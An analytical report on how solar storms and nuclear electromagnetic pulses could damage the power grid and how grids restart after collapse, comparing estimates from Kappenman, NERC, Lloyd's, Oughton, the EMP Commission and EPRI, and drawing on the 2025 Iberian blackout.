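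Grid operators could also disconnect lines to protect transformers. Verma and colleagues simulated this for Virginia, comparing the cost of a six-hour disconnection with that of a year's wait for new transformers. They tested three methods of choosing which lines to disconnect, and only one was worth its cost in all twelve storms they modeled. It avoided losses of up to $9.69 million a day and cost $204,000 each time. Choosing well is hard because disconnecting one line can have unwanted effects elsewhere on the network.

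### Quebec in 1989

The best-known case of a solar storm bringing down a grid is the Quebec blackout of March 13, 1989, which Kappenman reconstructed second by second. At 2:44 a.m. the system was running normally. Then the magnetic field over southern Quebec began changing at up to about 480 nanoteslas per minute. The induced current in the grid's highest-voltage transformers was modest, averaging about 12 amps per phase, but together the transformers drew an extra 1,600 megavars of reactive power.

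Quebec gets much of its electricity from dams far to the north, and it relied on machines called static var compensators to hold up the voltage along the lines. These switched on to meet the new demand. But the saturated transformers were also producing harmonics, stray currents at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, which overloaded the compensators. Relays disconnected all seven compensators on the five lines from the James Bay dams in about a minute. The lines soon disconnected too, taking away nearly half of the province's supply. Load shedding began but could not cut demand fast enough. The whole grid was down 92 seconds after the trouble started, and some six million people had no power for about nine hours.

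A voltage failure, which relays made worse, caused the collapse. Kappenman considers the compensators' settings too cautious because they protected one type of machine at the expense of the whole grid, and Hydro-Québec later loosened them. The collapse permanently damaged two large transformers, but he attributes this to voltage surges as circuit breakers opened in rapid succession, not to heat from the induced current.

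In the United States, where the grid stayed up, heat ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The current through it peaked at an estimated 90 amps per phase about 14 hours after Quebec's blackout began. The contrast with Quebec fits the idea that an early grid collapse protects equipment, but it is weak evidence because the current at Salem was several times Quebec's average and the transformer had a vulnerable design.

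Love and colleagues estimate that storms like this one occur about once every four solar cycles, or roughly every 44 years.

### Kappenman's estimate

The most alarming figures come from a 2010 study that Kappenman, of the engineering consultancy Metatech, prepared for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It simulates a storm of 4,800 nT/min over the eastern United States and half that west of the Mississippi, which he considered roughly a once-in-a-century event. In the simulation, reactive power demand rises by more than 100,000 megavars, induced currents reach 1,800 amps per phase in the worst-placed transformers, and the country could lose over 70% of its electrical service at once.

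That storm is ten times as intense as the 1989 disturbance that blacked out Quebec, but only about 2.4 times as intense as the same storm's peak over the Baltic, which was about 2,000 nT/min. Kappenman's scenario puts the peak over America instead. Modeling cited in *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) similarly suggests that an extreme storm could produce electric fields more than twice those of 1989. The evidence that a disturbance of this size has ever happened is indirect. Kappenman inferred a peak of around 5,000 nT/min from a report of 20 volts per kilometer in Sweden in 1921, and the largest value he could check against modern instruments was about 2,700 nT/min, in 1982.

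His assumption about the storm's extent seems less reliable. He based the scenario on a band of intense disturbance spanning 120 degrees of longitude and 5 degrees of latitude, which covers much of the densest part of the American grid. In the May 2024 storm, however, the strongest electric fields were isolated peaks.

Kappenman counted a transformer as at risk if its induced current would exceed a threshold. He used two thresholds because nobody knew what current would destroy a typical transformer. The lower one, 30 amps per phase, is about what the Salem design could withstand. The higher one, 90 amps, gives a more cautious count. Roughly twice as many transformers exceed the lower threshold as the higher one. In the northeastern quarter of the country, transformers serving about 30% of generating capacity exceed the lower threshold, and those serving about 15% exceed the higher one.

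The figures that made the subject famous also rely on the 90-amp threshold. In 2008 the US National Academies published the report of a workshop on severe space weather, which drew on Kappenman's simulations. It described more than 300 large transformers at risk, 130 million people without power and a full recovery taking 4 to 10 years. The 130 million is the population of the regions where the grid would collapse. The 4 to 10 years reflects the damage to transformers, and many people in those regions could get power back much sooner, although the two figures are often quoted together as if all 130 million would wait years. Kappenman wrote in 2010 that he was more certain about the collapse than about the damage, and that recovery could extend "into months in many parts of the impacted regions".

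Counting every transformer above a threshold as lost is also a crude way to predict damage. Kappenman reports that some transformers have survived more than 30 amps per phase and others have failed at much less. The method also doesn't account for how long the current flows. He estimated the area of collapse from a two-minute window at the storm's peak. If the grid collapsed that fast, many of the transformers on his list would lose power before they had time to overheat.

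Kappenman argues that two minutes can be enough to damage a transformer, citing the Salem transformer, where the highest current lasted less than that. But elsewhere in the study he puts its total exposure during the storm at 950 amp-minutes. If that figure is per phase, it equals more than ten minutes at the peak current, spread over a day in which the grid stayed on. Salem is therefore better evidence about a long storm on a working grid than about a sudden collapse.

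He also simulated a storm of 2,400 nT/min, which he expected about once in 30 years, and found about 216 transformers with at least Salem's exposure. That frequency is hard to believe, because in his own simulations such a storm puts three to six times as much reactive demand on the American grid as the 1989 storm did, and Love and colleagues expect even a storm like the one in 1989 only about once in 44 years. The two estimates use different measures of storms, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

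### The dispute with NERC

In 2012, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, concluded instead that the most likely worst-case result of a severe storm was voltage collapse, and that lasting damage would mainly affect transformers that were old or of a vulnerable design. If NERC is right, recovery from a storm would mostly involve restarting the grid.

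NERC also criticized the earlier government-sponsored studies, telling federal regulators that the studies had not involved industry experts and that the predictions of widespread damage were all "the product of the same principal authors". In *Comments of John G. Kappenman*, a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Kappenman replied that the industry had had many chances to take part. He described a two-day briefing for a NERC task force in July 2003, after which nobody raised problems with the analysis. At a 2008 workshop, he wrote, NERC's representative missed his talk and then dismissed the idea of a long outage as "over the top". He had also co-written a 2010 NERC report on rare, severe risks, which NERC edited and approved before its leadership changed.

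If this account is accurate, the complaint that nobody consulted the industry is wrong, but the complaint about authorship still stands. Several official reports that rest on one engineer's model count as one piece of evidence, however many agencies published them. Both sides had a financial interest, since utilities would have to pay for protection and Kappenman's firm offered services related to the threat.

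His argument about the physical evidence is stronger. Kappenman pointed out that equipment damage had begun at disturbances of only 60 to 100 nT/min, while historical storms had probably reached 5,000. In South Africa, which people had thought too far from the poles to be at much risk, the utility Eskom lost more than a dozen large transformers after the storms of October 2003 (Kappenman's 2010 study gives both 14 and 15), although the disturbance there stayed below 100 nT/min. Damage at such a low level suggests that thresholds of 30 or 90 amps could miss some transformers. It also points to a danger that NERC's conclusion does not cover well. A long, moderate storm might never bring down the voltage, so nothing would switch off the transformers while they heated.

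NERC's later standard, from 2014, calls for a heating assessment of a transformer if the benchmark storm would send 75 amps per phase or more through it. That threshold is fairly high, much closer to Kappenman's cautious threshold than to his lower one. Operators must repeat their wider vulnerability assessments every five years, according to *Brace for Impact* (2025), a review of how infrastructure operators prepared for the 2024 solar maximum.

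### Later estimates

Lloyd's *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013) modeled a repeat of the Carrington Event, the solar storm of 1859. Lloyd's expected a storm of that size about once every 150 years. It calculated the temperature inside each transformer, allowing for age and type, and treated a county as likely to be without power if most of the transformers serving it failed. It estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of an outage lasting from 16 days to two years, depending mainly on the supply of spare transformers.

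The low end of that range, 20 million people without power for 16 days, is 320 million person-days, about half of GovAI's cyberattack scenario. The high end, 40 million people for two years, is about 29 billion person-days, some forty times that scenario. Lloyd's estimated the cost at $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion by multiplying the lost electricity by average interruption costs and assuming that costs rise in proportion to time. USGS's *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* repeats the figure. The estimate appears often but deserves less weight than that suggests, because a cost per hour taken from ordinary outages is a poor guide to a blackout lasting months.

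Rivers and colleagues work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies global catastrophes. They estimated that a 1-in-10,000-year storm would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. Their figure is far lower than the previous estimate, even though it is for a much rarer storm, but it still amounts to more than 10 million people.

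The result depends heavily on the supply of spare transformers. Rivers and colleagues assumed that every area could replace a third of its transformers, so an area loses power only if more than a third overheat. They based this on a remark in Kappenman's 2010 study that utilities usually buy one extra single-phase transformer for each bank of three. But that practice doesn't help where one large unit handles all three phases, as Kappenman estimated is the case for 85% of American transformers in the 345,000-volt class. He also found that one spare might serve as many as six power plants for the transformers that connect them to the grid, and he concluded that differences in design made sharing spares largely unworkable. The assumption that every area could replace a third of its transformers is therefore probably much too generous.

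Rivers and colleagues may also have modeled too weak a storm. They projected 10,000 years of storms from 37 years of magnetic records at a single station in Fresno, California. The scale on their map of a 1-in-100-year storm is marked from 0.01 to 1 volt per kilometer. For the 1989 storm, Kappenman estimated 1.5 volts per kilometer in Quebec, and Enlit reports that geophysicists calculated a peak of nearly 23 at a site in Maine. Fields as low as those on the map would cause little damage in the model, regardless of its assumptions about spares.

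The most detailed American estimate is in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, by Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024; published in AGU Advances in 2026). They combined measurements of the ground's electrical properties with a map of 10,464 substations, calculated each substation's probability of failure, and assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation. According to the published results, as reported in the American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos, a 250-year storm would cut power to up to 5 million people and more than 135,000 businesses and cost $1.81 billion a day. A 100-year storm would cut power to 3.5 million people. Direct losses in the larger storm would be nearly $200 per person per day, close to the figures for the 2003 blackout and the cyberattack scenarios.

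The preprint instead gives 5.7 million people and $2.04 billion a day for the 250-year storm. The difference is only about 13%, but each version's central estimate lies outside the other's 95% interval, which is $1.65 billion to $1.96 billion in the published paper and $1.86 billion to $2.22 billion in the preprint. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the model's inputs, as Oughton and colleagues explain, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

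Oughton and colleagues tested their model against the May 2024 storm by comparing its simulated currents with measurements from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility. The correlation ranged from 0.70 at the best site to 0.02 at the worst, and at some sites the model was less accurate than guessing the average. It was more accurate for the slow variations that matter most for heating. The researchers estimate that the storm fell between the 50-year and 100-year levels, yet it caused no large blackout in the United States. Either damage rises steeply just beyond the 2024 level, or the model overestimates damage from 100-year storms.

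### Why the numbers differ

Much of the disagreement is about what each estimate counts.

| Estimate | Storm | What counts as losing power | People affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies workshop, 2008 | 4,800 nT/min | Living where the grid collapses | 130 million in the US | 4–10 years for full recovery |
| Lloyd's | Carrington-level, about 1 in 150 years | Most transformers serving a county fail | 20–40 million in the US | 16 days to 2 years |
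| Rivers and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 years | More than a third of an area's transformers overheat | About 1% of Europe and North America | Months to years |
| Oughton and colleagues | 1 in 250 years | The nearest substation fails | 5 million (published) or 5.7 million (preprint) in the US | Not modeled |

Only the workshop's figure includes voltage collapse. The others count heat damage or something close to it, which affects fewer people. Lloyd's left out voltage collapse because modeling it requires detailed data on each transformer and a full simulation of how alternating current flows through the grid. Utilities keep much of the transformer data private, partly for security.

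Oughton and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because it excludes voltage collapse and cascading failures. That is surely right for the number of people who would lose power on the first day. A storm blacked out Quebec's whole grid even though the currents it induced there were mostly too small to burn out transformers, so a model of heat damage alone would have missed nearly all of that blackout.

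The estimate by Oughton and colleagues is less clearly a lower bound on destroyed equipment. They count a substation as failed if a relay wrongly disconnects it, which operators might fix the same day. They also assume every site reaches its peak field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. If the voltage collapsed early, some transformers that fail in the model would survive. Adding voltage collapse to the model could therefore raise the number of people without power and lower the number who wait months to get it back.

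This evidence suggests that a severe storm is more likely to cause a very large blackout lasting days, with longer outages in some places, than to leave 130 million people without power for years. The longer outages could still be very serious. Lloyd's estimates that a storm weaker than the Carrington Event might damage only 10 to 20 transformers, but that this could cause a prolonged blackout if they all served the same densely populated stretch of the Atlantic coast.

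## How much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy

A solar storm strains transformers but does little direct harm to the electronics that control a grid. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere would threaten both. Its electromagnetic pulse (EMP) could disable relays and control computers across a whole region in about a millionth of a second. This is the physical event most like the mass failure of control systems that a hostile AI or a bad software update might cause. Most of the evidence comes from two groups that disagree, a commission that reported to Congress and a utility-funded research institute.

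### The three parts of the pulse

Engineers divide the pulse into E1, E2 and E3, in order of arrival. E1 is the part that harms electronics. Its electric field can reach 50,000 volts per meter and rises in about 2.5 billionths of a second, according to EPRI's 2020 status report, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*. Cables pick up the field like antennas and carry a surge into whatever they connect to. The field can also act on a device directly.

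E2 lasts from about a microsecond to ten milliseconds and resembles a nearby lightning strike. EPRI does not expect it to damage the transmission system, because its field is too weak, at about 100 volts per meter.

E3 lasts from a second to several minutes. Its field is about a million times weaker than E1's, at tens of volts per kilometer, but it changes slowly enough to drive currents along power lines and saturate transformers, as a solar storm does. The 1989 solar storm lasted for hours but reached only about 1.5 volts per kilometer in Quebec.

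E1 reaches everything within sight of the explosion. For a burst at height h, that area is

A = 2πR²h / (R + h)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers. A burst at an altitude of 200 kilometers covers 7.8 million square kilometers, nearly the area of the contiguous United States, while one at 75 kilometers covers about 3 million. Equipment near the edge of the covered area is exposed to a much weaker field than the peak.

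### What the EMP Commission found

In 2004 the EMP Commission, which Congress had created, warned that damage from one of the three successive pulses can worsen the damage from the next. The first pulse, E1, might disable the relays that would otherwise disconnect a transformer before the last pulse, E3, harmed it.

Engineers ran common industrial control systems inside a government EMP simulator for the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). Every system failed, though in different ways. On a single device, one connection might work normally, another badly and a third not at all. Some units could report incorrect readings, which may be harder for an operator to handle than a blank screen.

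The commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up about seven times the surge of a 25-foot one. It expected surges of 100 to 700 amps on typical network cables, and the failures in its tests occurred near the bottom of that range. But the simulator did not fully reproduce an attack, so the commission had to use judgment to estimate the effects on a real grid. It also counted anything from degraded performance to physical damage as a failure.

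The commission expected E1 to disrupt many relays and perhaps damage them. It also worried about power plants, which normally shut themselves down safely when the grid fails. A safe shutdown depends on many controllers working together. If some fail, a coal furnace can explode or implode, a turbine shaft can sag, and bearings can seize for lack of oil. Repairs could take months, or in some cases years. The commission thought losing even a few plants this way would seriously slow the restoration of power.

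### EPRI's estimates

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a three-year project on EMP with 63 American utilities (Horton, 2019, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*). The project studied E3 first, and in February 2017 EPRI concluded that a single burst would put only a limited number of transformers at risk of heat damage (EPRI, 2017).

A second study, EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017), tested whether E3 would make the grid's voltage collapse. Engineers simulated a separate burst over each of 11 targets, with a peak field of 24 volts per kilometer and the grid at summer peak demand. The voltage collapsed in five of the simulations, and a local collapse was possible in two more. EPRI estimated that each of the five full collapses would cover several states or more, but none would cover the whole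 country. In the largest case by demand, customers drawing about 60,300 megawatts lost power before the simulation broke down, almost as much as in the whole 2003 blackout.

For the other four targets, the grid would still need automatic controls to keep its frequency steady after the 112 simulated seconds. The study left out E1, which could disable those controls.

EPRI studied E1 in its final report, of April 2019. Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied a model of the field from a one-megaton weapon at 200 kilometers, with a peak of 25,000 volts per meter. EPRI also ran a more severe case at 50,000 volts per meter. In laboratory tests, EPRI's engineers exposed relays directly to the field and injected surges into their wiring, then compared the surges that broke them with those the model predicted. The relays withstood the field better than expected, but injected surges broke them at lower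 voltages than expected.

According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, the weaker pulse would disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in an interconnected network, and the stronger one about 15%. EPRI thought E1 alone was unlikely to black out a whole network at once, but that E1 and E3 together could cause a regional blackout. Randy Horton, who ran the research, told Utility Dive that it did not support claims of a blackout lasting many months and killing nine in ten Americans.

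EPRI revised its assumptions in *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022), which changed its transformer counts. The table gives the range across the same 11 targets.

| Source of the E3 field | Peak field (volts per kilometer) | Heating models used | Transformers at risk per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 35 | 5 | 3–21 |
| Los Alamos | 35 | 89 | 13–49 |
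| Energy Department strength, EMP Commission pattern | 25 | 89 | 0–1 |
| Energy Department strength, EMP Commission pattern | 50 | 89 | 2–8 |

Each count is a weighted average,

E = 0.36·X₁ + 0.25·X₂ + 0.39·X₃

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the numbers of transformers that would overheat if the whole fleet were in good, middling or poor condition, respectively. The weights are EPRI's estimates of the share of the fleet in each condition. If every transformer were in good condition, the highest count in the table would fall from 49 to 11.

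The Los Alamos field puts more transformers at risk than the stronger 50-volt field because it covers a much larger area. One vulnerable transformer design accounts for most of the increase from 21 to 49. Two of EPRI's assumptions raise the counts. EPRI did not know which transformers have the vulnerable design, so it gave every transformer the hottest result from all 89 models. It also assumed the grid stayed on throughout, which keeps the transformers heating for as long as possible.

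Even the highest of these counts is far below the figure of more than 300 transformers often cited in discussions of EMP. That figure comes from Kappenman's simulation of a solar storm. *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a summary of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 2010 reports, calls solar storms "naturally occurring EMPs", which makes the two easy to confuse.

### The dispute over thresholds

The most detailed criticism of EPRI's 2019 report is the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report*. The task force has more than 360 members from the military, government, universities and industry. Its main objection to EPRI's findings on E1 is that relays in the EMP Commission's tests began to malfunction, with some damage, at injected surges of 3 to 5 kilovolts, while EPRI reported failures only at 15 kilovolts and above.

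If the lower threshold is right, EPRI's figures of 5% and 15% are too low. The size of the error depends on how many relays would receive a surge between the two thresholds, a number the task force does not estimate.

However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. The commission's threshold marks the start of serious upsets as well as damage, and a relay that has only been upset may work again after a restart. Those tests also date from 2003, and EPRI did not name the relays it used, so outsiders can't check whether the models were comparable. The task force also reports the number inconsistently, giving 3 to 5 kilovolts as the surge in the wiring in one place and 3 to 5 kilovolts per meter as the field around the equipment in another.

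*Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) reports a third set of tests, from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Engineers put three relay models in fields of 74,000 to 90,000 volts per meter. None suffered lasting damage, although the display on one unit locked up. All three models failed when the engineers injected surges at the level of a military protection standard into the wiring. This agrees with EPRI's conclusion that the wiring is the weak point. The tests don't establish how large a surge makes a relay fail, because the standard is deliberately severe and a pulse generator's rated output is higher than the current that enters the relay.

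Rooney and colleagues then added ordinary surge protection, without any special shielding. Two of the models survived the full test unharmed, and the third withstood more than five times as much as before. They also tested a power plant controller, which failed at currents a tenth to a third of the military level. This gives some support to the commission's concern about power plants, which EPRI's 2019 study left out, but the result covers only one manufacturer's equipment.

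The task force also objects to the fields EPRI assumed, arguing that a burst at 75 kilometers would produce a much stronger E1 peak than one at 200. The objection is fair for EPRI's case of 25,000 volts per meter, but EPRI's severe case already uses the 50,000 volts per meter that the task force cites as the international standard. A lower burst would also cover less than half the area, so an attacker would need more than one weapon to get both the higher peak and the wider reach.

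For E3, the commission recommended planning for 85 volts per kilometer, based on Soviet nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1962. EPRI used 35 in 2019. The Energy Department later chose 25 for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones, both closer to EPRI's figure. But doubling the field from 25 to 50 raised the worst-case count from one transformer to eight, and EPRI's 2022 study did not include a field as high as 85.

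George Baker, an adviser to the commission, said in a statement from Resilient Societies (2019), a group that campaigns for grid protection, that EPRI had not tested high-voltage transformers at realistic threat levels, so its counts depend on models. The task force adds that E3 currents could stop circuit breakers from opening, leaving transformers connected when they should be off. EPRI's method already accounts for the resulting overheating, since it assumes that nothing disconnects, but it does not account for short circuits that disabled relays fail to clear.

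EPRI's claim that the grid would remain stable after E1 has the weakest support. According to the task force, EPRI found about 21,500 line ends affected, picked 1% of them at random, and simulated those 215 disconnecting together. The simulated grid remained stable, but this was a single run, and EPRI acknowledged it was not conclusive. Real failures would also cluster where the field was strongest.

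There is some evidence that few lines would disconnect at once. Rooney and colleagues found that a relay did not respond to a surge shorter than about four milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer than the E1 pulse. A relay that survived the pulse would therefore probably not disconnect its line by mistake, but nobody knows what a broken relay would do.

Utilities fund EPRI and would have to pay for much of the protection, at least at first, so they have an interest in low damage estimates. The commission had public funding, but its relay threshold comes from a 2003 Metatech report that Kappenman co-wrote, so NERC's complaint about shared authorship applies to it too. Horton led most of EPRI's work, so the reassuring studies aren't independent of one another either.

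The two sides are closer on recovery than on the size of the blackout. EPRI accepts that E1 damage could significantly slow the return of power. Horton expected recovery to resemble that from past blackouts only if utilities protected their equipment against E1. By November 2020, EPRI had trials of such protection under way at 19 substations, and one trial was finished. For comparison, the solar storm model by Oughton and colleagues included more than 10,000 substations.

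### What carries over to a software failure

An EMP would leave thousands of small devices broken or suspect at the same time, and a fault or attack in widely shared software could do the same. Utilities would face a similar shortage of skilled people in both cases. The EMP Commission pointed out that automation has let utilities operate with small staffs, few of whom could run the equipment by hand. Repair crews are also only large enough for routine work.

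An engineer also has to program each replacement relay for its place in the grid. Suppose a crew could replace and program the relays at two line ends a day. At that pace, 200 crews would need about 54 days to repair 21,500 line ends. Both the pace and the number of crews are invented, and operators would start with the lines they needed most. But the example shows how a blackout could last a long time even if every large transformer survived.

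Even undamaged devices would slow recovery, because operators would have to check a power plant's protective systems before restarting it. A faulty protective system could let the plant wreck itself. After an EMP, operators would look for burned-out circuits and false readings. The altered settings or hidden code they would look for after a software failure can be harder to see.

The findings on physical destruction apply much less well to a software failure. If the hardware is intact, engineers can reload clean software, sometimes remotely, whereas they have to replace a burned-out relay on site. Attackers can also ruin control equipment through its software, as they did in Poland in 2025. But a software failure would not produce E3, so it would not send damaging currents through transformers across a whole region.

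An EMP affects every kind of electronics within its reach, including the telephones and water systems that repair crews rely on, but it doesn't reach past the horizon. A software fault would affect equipment that runs the same code, at any distance, and could spare other equipment in the same substation. Spare relays would be valuable after an EMP but of little use after a software failure if they had the same fault.

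## Restarting a grid that has gone dark

Operators have to restart a collapsed grid in stages, even if every relay and transformer has survived. Most large power plants need electricity to start, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), because they have to run pumps, fans and control equipment before they can produce any power. In a black start, operators begin with the few plants that can start alone and use their power to start the others. In April 2025, operators in Spain and Portugal restored both national grids in less than a day. Cuba's grid collapsed completely eight times in the first nine months of 2026, sometimes only days after operators had restored it.

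### Finding out what still works

Operators first need to know which equipment is sound and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. They usually open most of the breakers, because the first generator to start would stall if it had to supply a whole city. Both steps require working sensors and communications, and staff who can drive to a substation when remote signals fail.

A false reading can do more harm than a missing one. Walter Weiss managed RADICS, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program on restarting grids under cyberattack. In DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), he gives the example of a substation that appears on the operators' screens to have power when it has none, so nobody would think to restore the area it serves.

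Faulty hardware causes delays too. The Spanish government's 2025 inquiry found that on the night of the Iberian blackout, a circuit breaker at the Cartelle substation kept operators from connecting one of the lines to Portugal for five hours. This did little harm because other lines to Portugal were already working. The same fault on the only route to a large power plant would have delayed everything beyond it.

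### Starting the first generators

Hydroelectric plants are well suited to a black start because a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates, and the water then turns the turbines. Some gas turbines can also start from a diesel generator. Either kind of plant needs its water or fuel on site, and its controls have to hold the frequency steady without help from other generators. That is harder than normal operation, in which a generator synchronizes with hundreds of others.

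Plants that are supposed to be able to start without outside power often fail to do so. Portugal had two under contract, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. The timeline from ENTSO-E (2025) shows that both had failed attempts before one succeeded at 4:11 p.m. and the other at 5:26 p.m. The grid had collapsed at 12:33 p.m., so Portugal spent more than three and a half hours without a working island of its own. In Spain, several plants legally required to start alone could not run stably and joined the system only when power reached them from elsewhere.

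ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) includes black-start capability and testing among its main recommendations. According to Digital Substation, the report calls for mandatory tests every three years and after any significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection systems.

### Carrying power to larger plants

Operators then send power from the first generator to a larger plant along a cranking path, which the security company Sophos describes as a part of the system that operators can isolate and energize to start other generators.

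High voltage is a common problem on this path. A long line with almost nothing connected to it produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. A 400,000-volt overhead line produces roughly 0.6 megavars per kilometer, so 100 kilometers produces about 60 megavars. A 50 MW hydroelectric generator might absorb less than half of that. Reactive power rises with the square of the voltage, so the same length of line at 220,000 volts produces about 18 megavars, which the generator could probably absorb.

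To keep the voltage from rising too high, operators can choose lower-voltage lines, switch on reactors (devices that absorb reactive power) or connect some customers at the far end of the line. If the voltage still rises too high, relays disconnect the line and operators have to try again. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that some lines disconnected repeatedly during the Iberian restart.

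Larger plants also take time to start once power arrives. Shortly before the blackout, the Spanish operator had called for one more conventional generator to help control the voltage. The generator needed an hour and a half to start, even with the grid still live, and the grid collapsed before it was ready. During the restart, the first thermal generator connected at 3:14 p.m. Thirteen were connected by 9:20 p.m. and 31 by 3:09 a.m. Some of the earliest power went to nuclear plants, which needed it to run their own equipment.

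### Returning power to customers in small blocks

Many thermal plants can't run stably at very low output, so operators have to connect customers to give them enough load. But each block of customers suddenly adds demand to a very small grid, which lowers its frequency. The frequency falls faster when fewer generators are spinning, because there is less energy stored in their rotation.

Portuguese operators began with blocks of demand of about 5 MW, according to INESC TEC. On an island with one 50 MW generator and an inertia constant of 3 seconds, connecting 5 MW would make the frequency start to fall at 50 × 5 / (2 × 3 × 50), or 0.83 Hz per second, by the earlier formula. It would pass 49 Hz, where European grids begin to cut customers off automatically, in 1.2 seconds unless the generator responded first. On an island with 5,000 MW of generators, the same block would make it fall by less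 than 0.01 Hz per second.

This is why a restart begins slowly and then speeds up. North American operators commonly limit each block of load to about 5% of the generating capacity already running, so the blocks can grow as the island does. A connection to a working neighboring grid also allows larger blocks. Spain, which was connected to the generators of continental Europe, first restored a 31 MW load at the border town of Irún, about six times the size of Portugal's first steps.

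Customers also tend to draw more power after an outage than they did before it, which engineers call cold load pickup. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally take turns, since each one runs only part of the time. After several hours without power, every refrigerator is warm and every heated house is cold, so they all switch on together. The demand when power returns is roughly

L = L₀ · (1 − s + s/d)

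L₀ is the normal demand, s is the share of it from appliances with thermostats, and d is the fraction of the time those appliances normally run. If these appliances make up half of demand and normally run 40% of the time, the returning load is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5/0.4, or 1.75, times normal. A block that operators expected to draw 5 MW would draw 8.75 MW, and the frequency on the small island would begin to fall at about 1.5 Hz per second.

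The excess demand fades as houses and refrigerators return to their usual temperatures, which can take from half an hour to several hours. Motors also draw several times their normal current for a few seconds as they start. Many rooftop solar panels wait a few minutes before reconnecting, and until they do, the grid has to supply the demand they normally meet. Operators who plan their blocks from ordinary demand records could easily overload the island.

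### Joining the islands

Restarting a grid from several places at once is faster than working outward from one, and if one of the restarted sections, or islands, fails, the others keep running. Spain's plans divide the country into seven zones. Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands were operating there by 3:30 p.m. on the day of the blackout. Of the three main ones, those in Catalonia and the Basque Country drew power from France, and the one in the south drew power from Morocco.

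The Moroccan connection failed at 2:34 p.m., an hour and a half after it first brought power, and operators had to restart the southern island. The northern islands were separate and kept running.

Before operators can connect two islands, the islands must match in voltage, frequency and phase, which is the position of the current in its cycle. If one island runs at 50.00 Hz and the other at 50.05 Hz, their phases line up once every 20 seconds, and operators have to close the breaker near that moment. Closing it at the wrong moment sends a huge current between the islands and wrenches the generators' shafts. Relays normally block the breaker until the match is close enough, but they need correct readings from both sides.

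Most of Spain's electrical islands were joined between 5:49 p.m. and 7:53 p.m. At 6:36 p.m. a line from Spain also brought power to Portugal, which until then had relied only on its own two islands.

### The battery deadline

The relays, breakers and communications equipment in a substation run on batteries when the grid is dead. Utilities commonly size the batteries to last about eight hours, and each time a breaker operates, it uses some of the charge. Once the batteries run out, operators in the control room can no longer monitor or control the substation, and its relays can no longer protect it, so a crew has to bring a generator.

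Telephone networks have a similar limit. Large exchanges often have diesel generators, but many mobile phone sites have only a few hours of battery power. Crews therefore lose mobile service at about the time they have to start visiting substations in person. If the restart outlasts these batteries, it slows down, because each remaining substation takes more work than the ones before it.

Half of Spain's demand was still without power at about 10:30 p.m., ten hours after the collapse. Several distribution companies couldn't operate some substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers. They sent crews, who had trouble communicating with the control centers. Flat batteries or broken communications links could explain both problems. Either way, rural areas were at a disadvantage because they had more substations to recover for the same amount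 of demand.

### How long real restarts have taken

Times to full restoration are hard to compare because sources measure them to different endpoints. Spain's national grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that every transmission substation had power by 4:00 a.m., 15.5 hours after the blackout began, and that 99.95% of demand was back by 7:00 a.m., after 18.5 hours. Some distribution companies finished only around midday, and the operator declared supply fully restored at 2:36 p.m., after 26 hours. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) gives about 17 hours.

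| Blackout | Cause | People affected | Outside help | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1989 | Solar storm, then voltage collapse | 6 million | Power bought from neighboring provinces | About 9 hours, with 17% of customers still waiting |
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | Line failures and a cascade | 50 million | Live grids on several sides | Up to 4 days in some parts of the US; rolling blackouts for over a week in parts of Ontario |
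| Spain, 2025 | Excess voltage | Nearly 60 million, including Portugal | France after 11 minutes, Morocco after 31 | 15.5 hours for the transmission grid, 18.5 for 99.95% of demand |
| Portugal, 2025 | Collapse spread from Spain | Included above | Spain after 6 hours | 12 hours for the transmission grid |
| Cuba, September 2026 | Two lines failed on a grid short of fuel | About 10 million | None | Reconnected the next day; many homes waited longer |

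The number of people who lose power is a poor predictor of how long restoring it will take. The Iberian blackout affected more people than the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, yet Iberia recovered faster, partly because Spain could draw on hydroelectric dams and gas plants. Ontario relied heavily on nuclear reactors, and several of those that shut down in 2003 took days to return to service.

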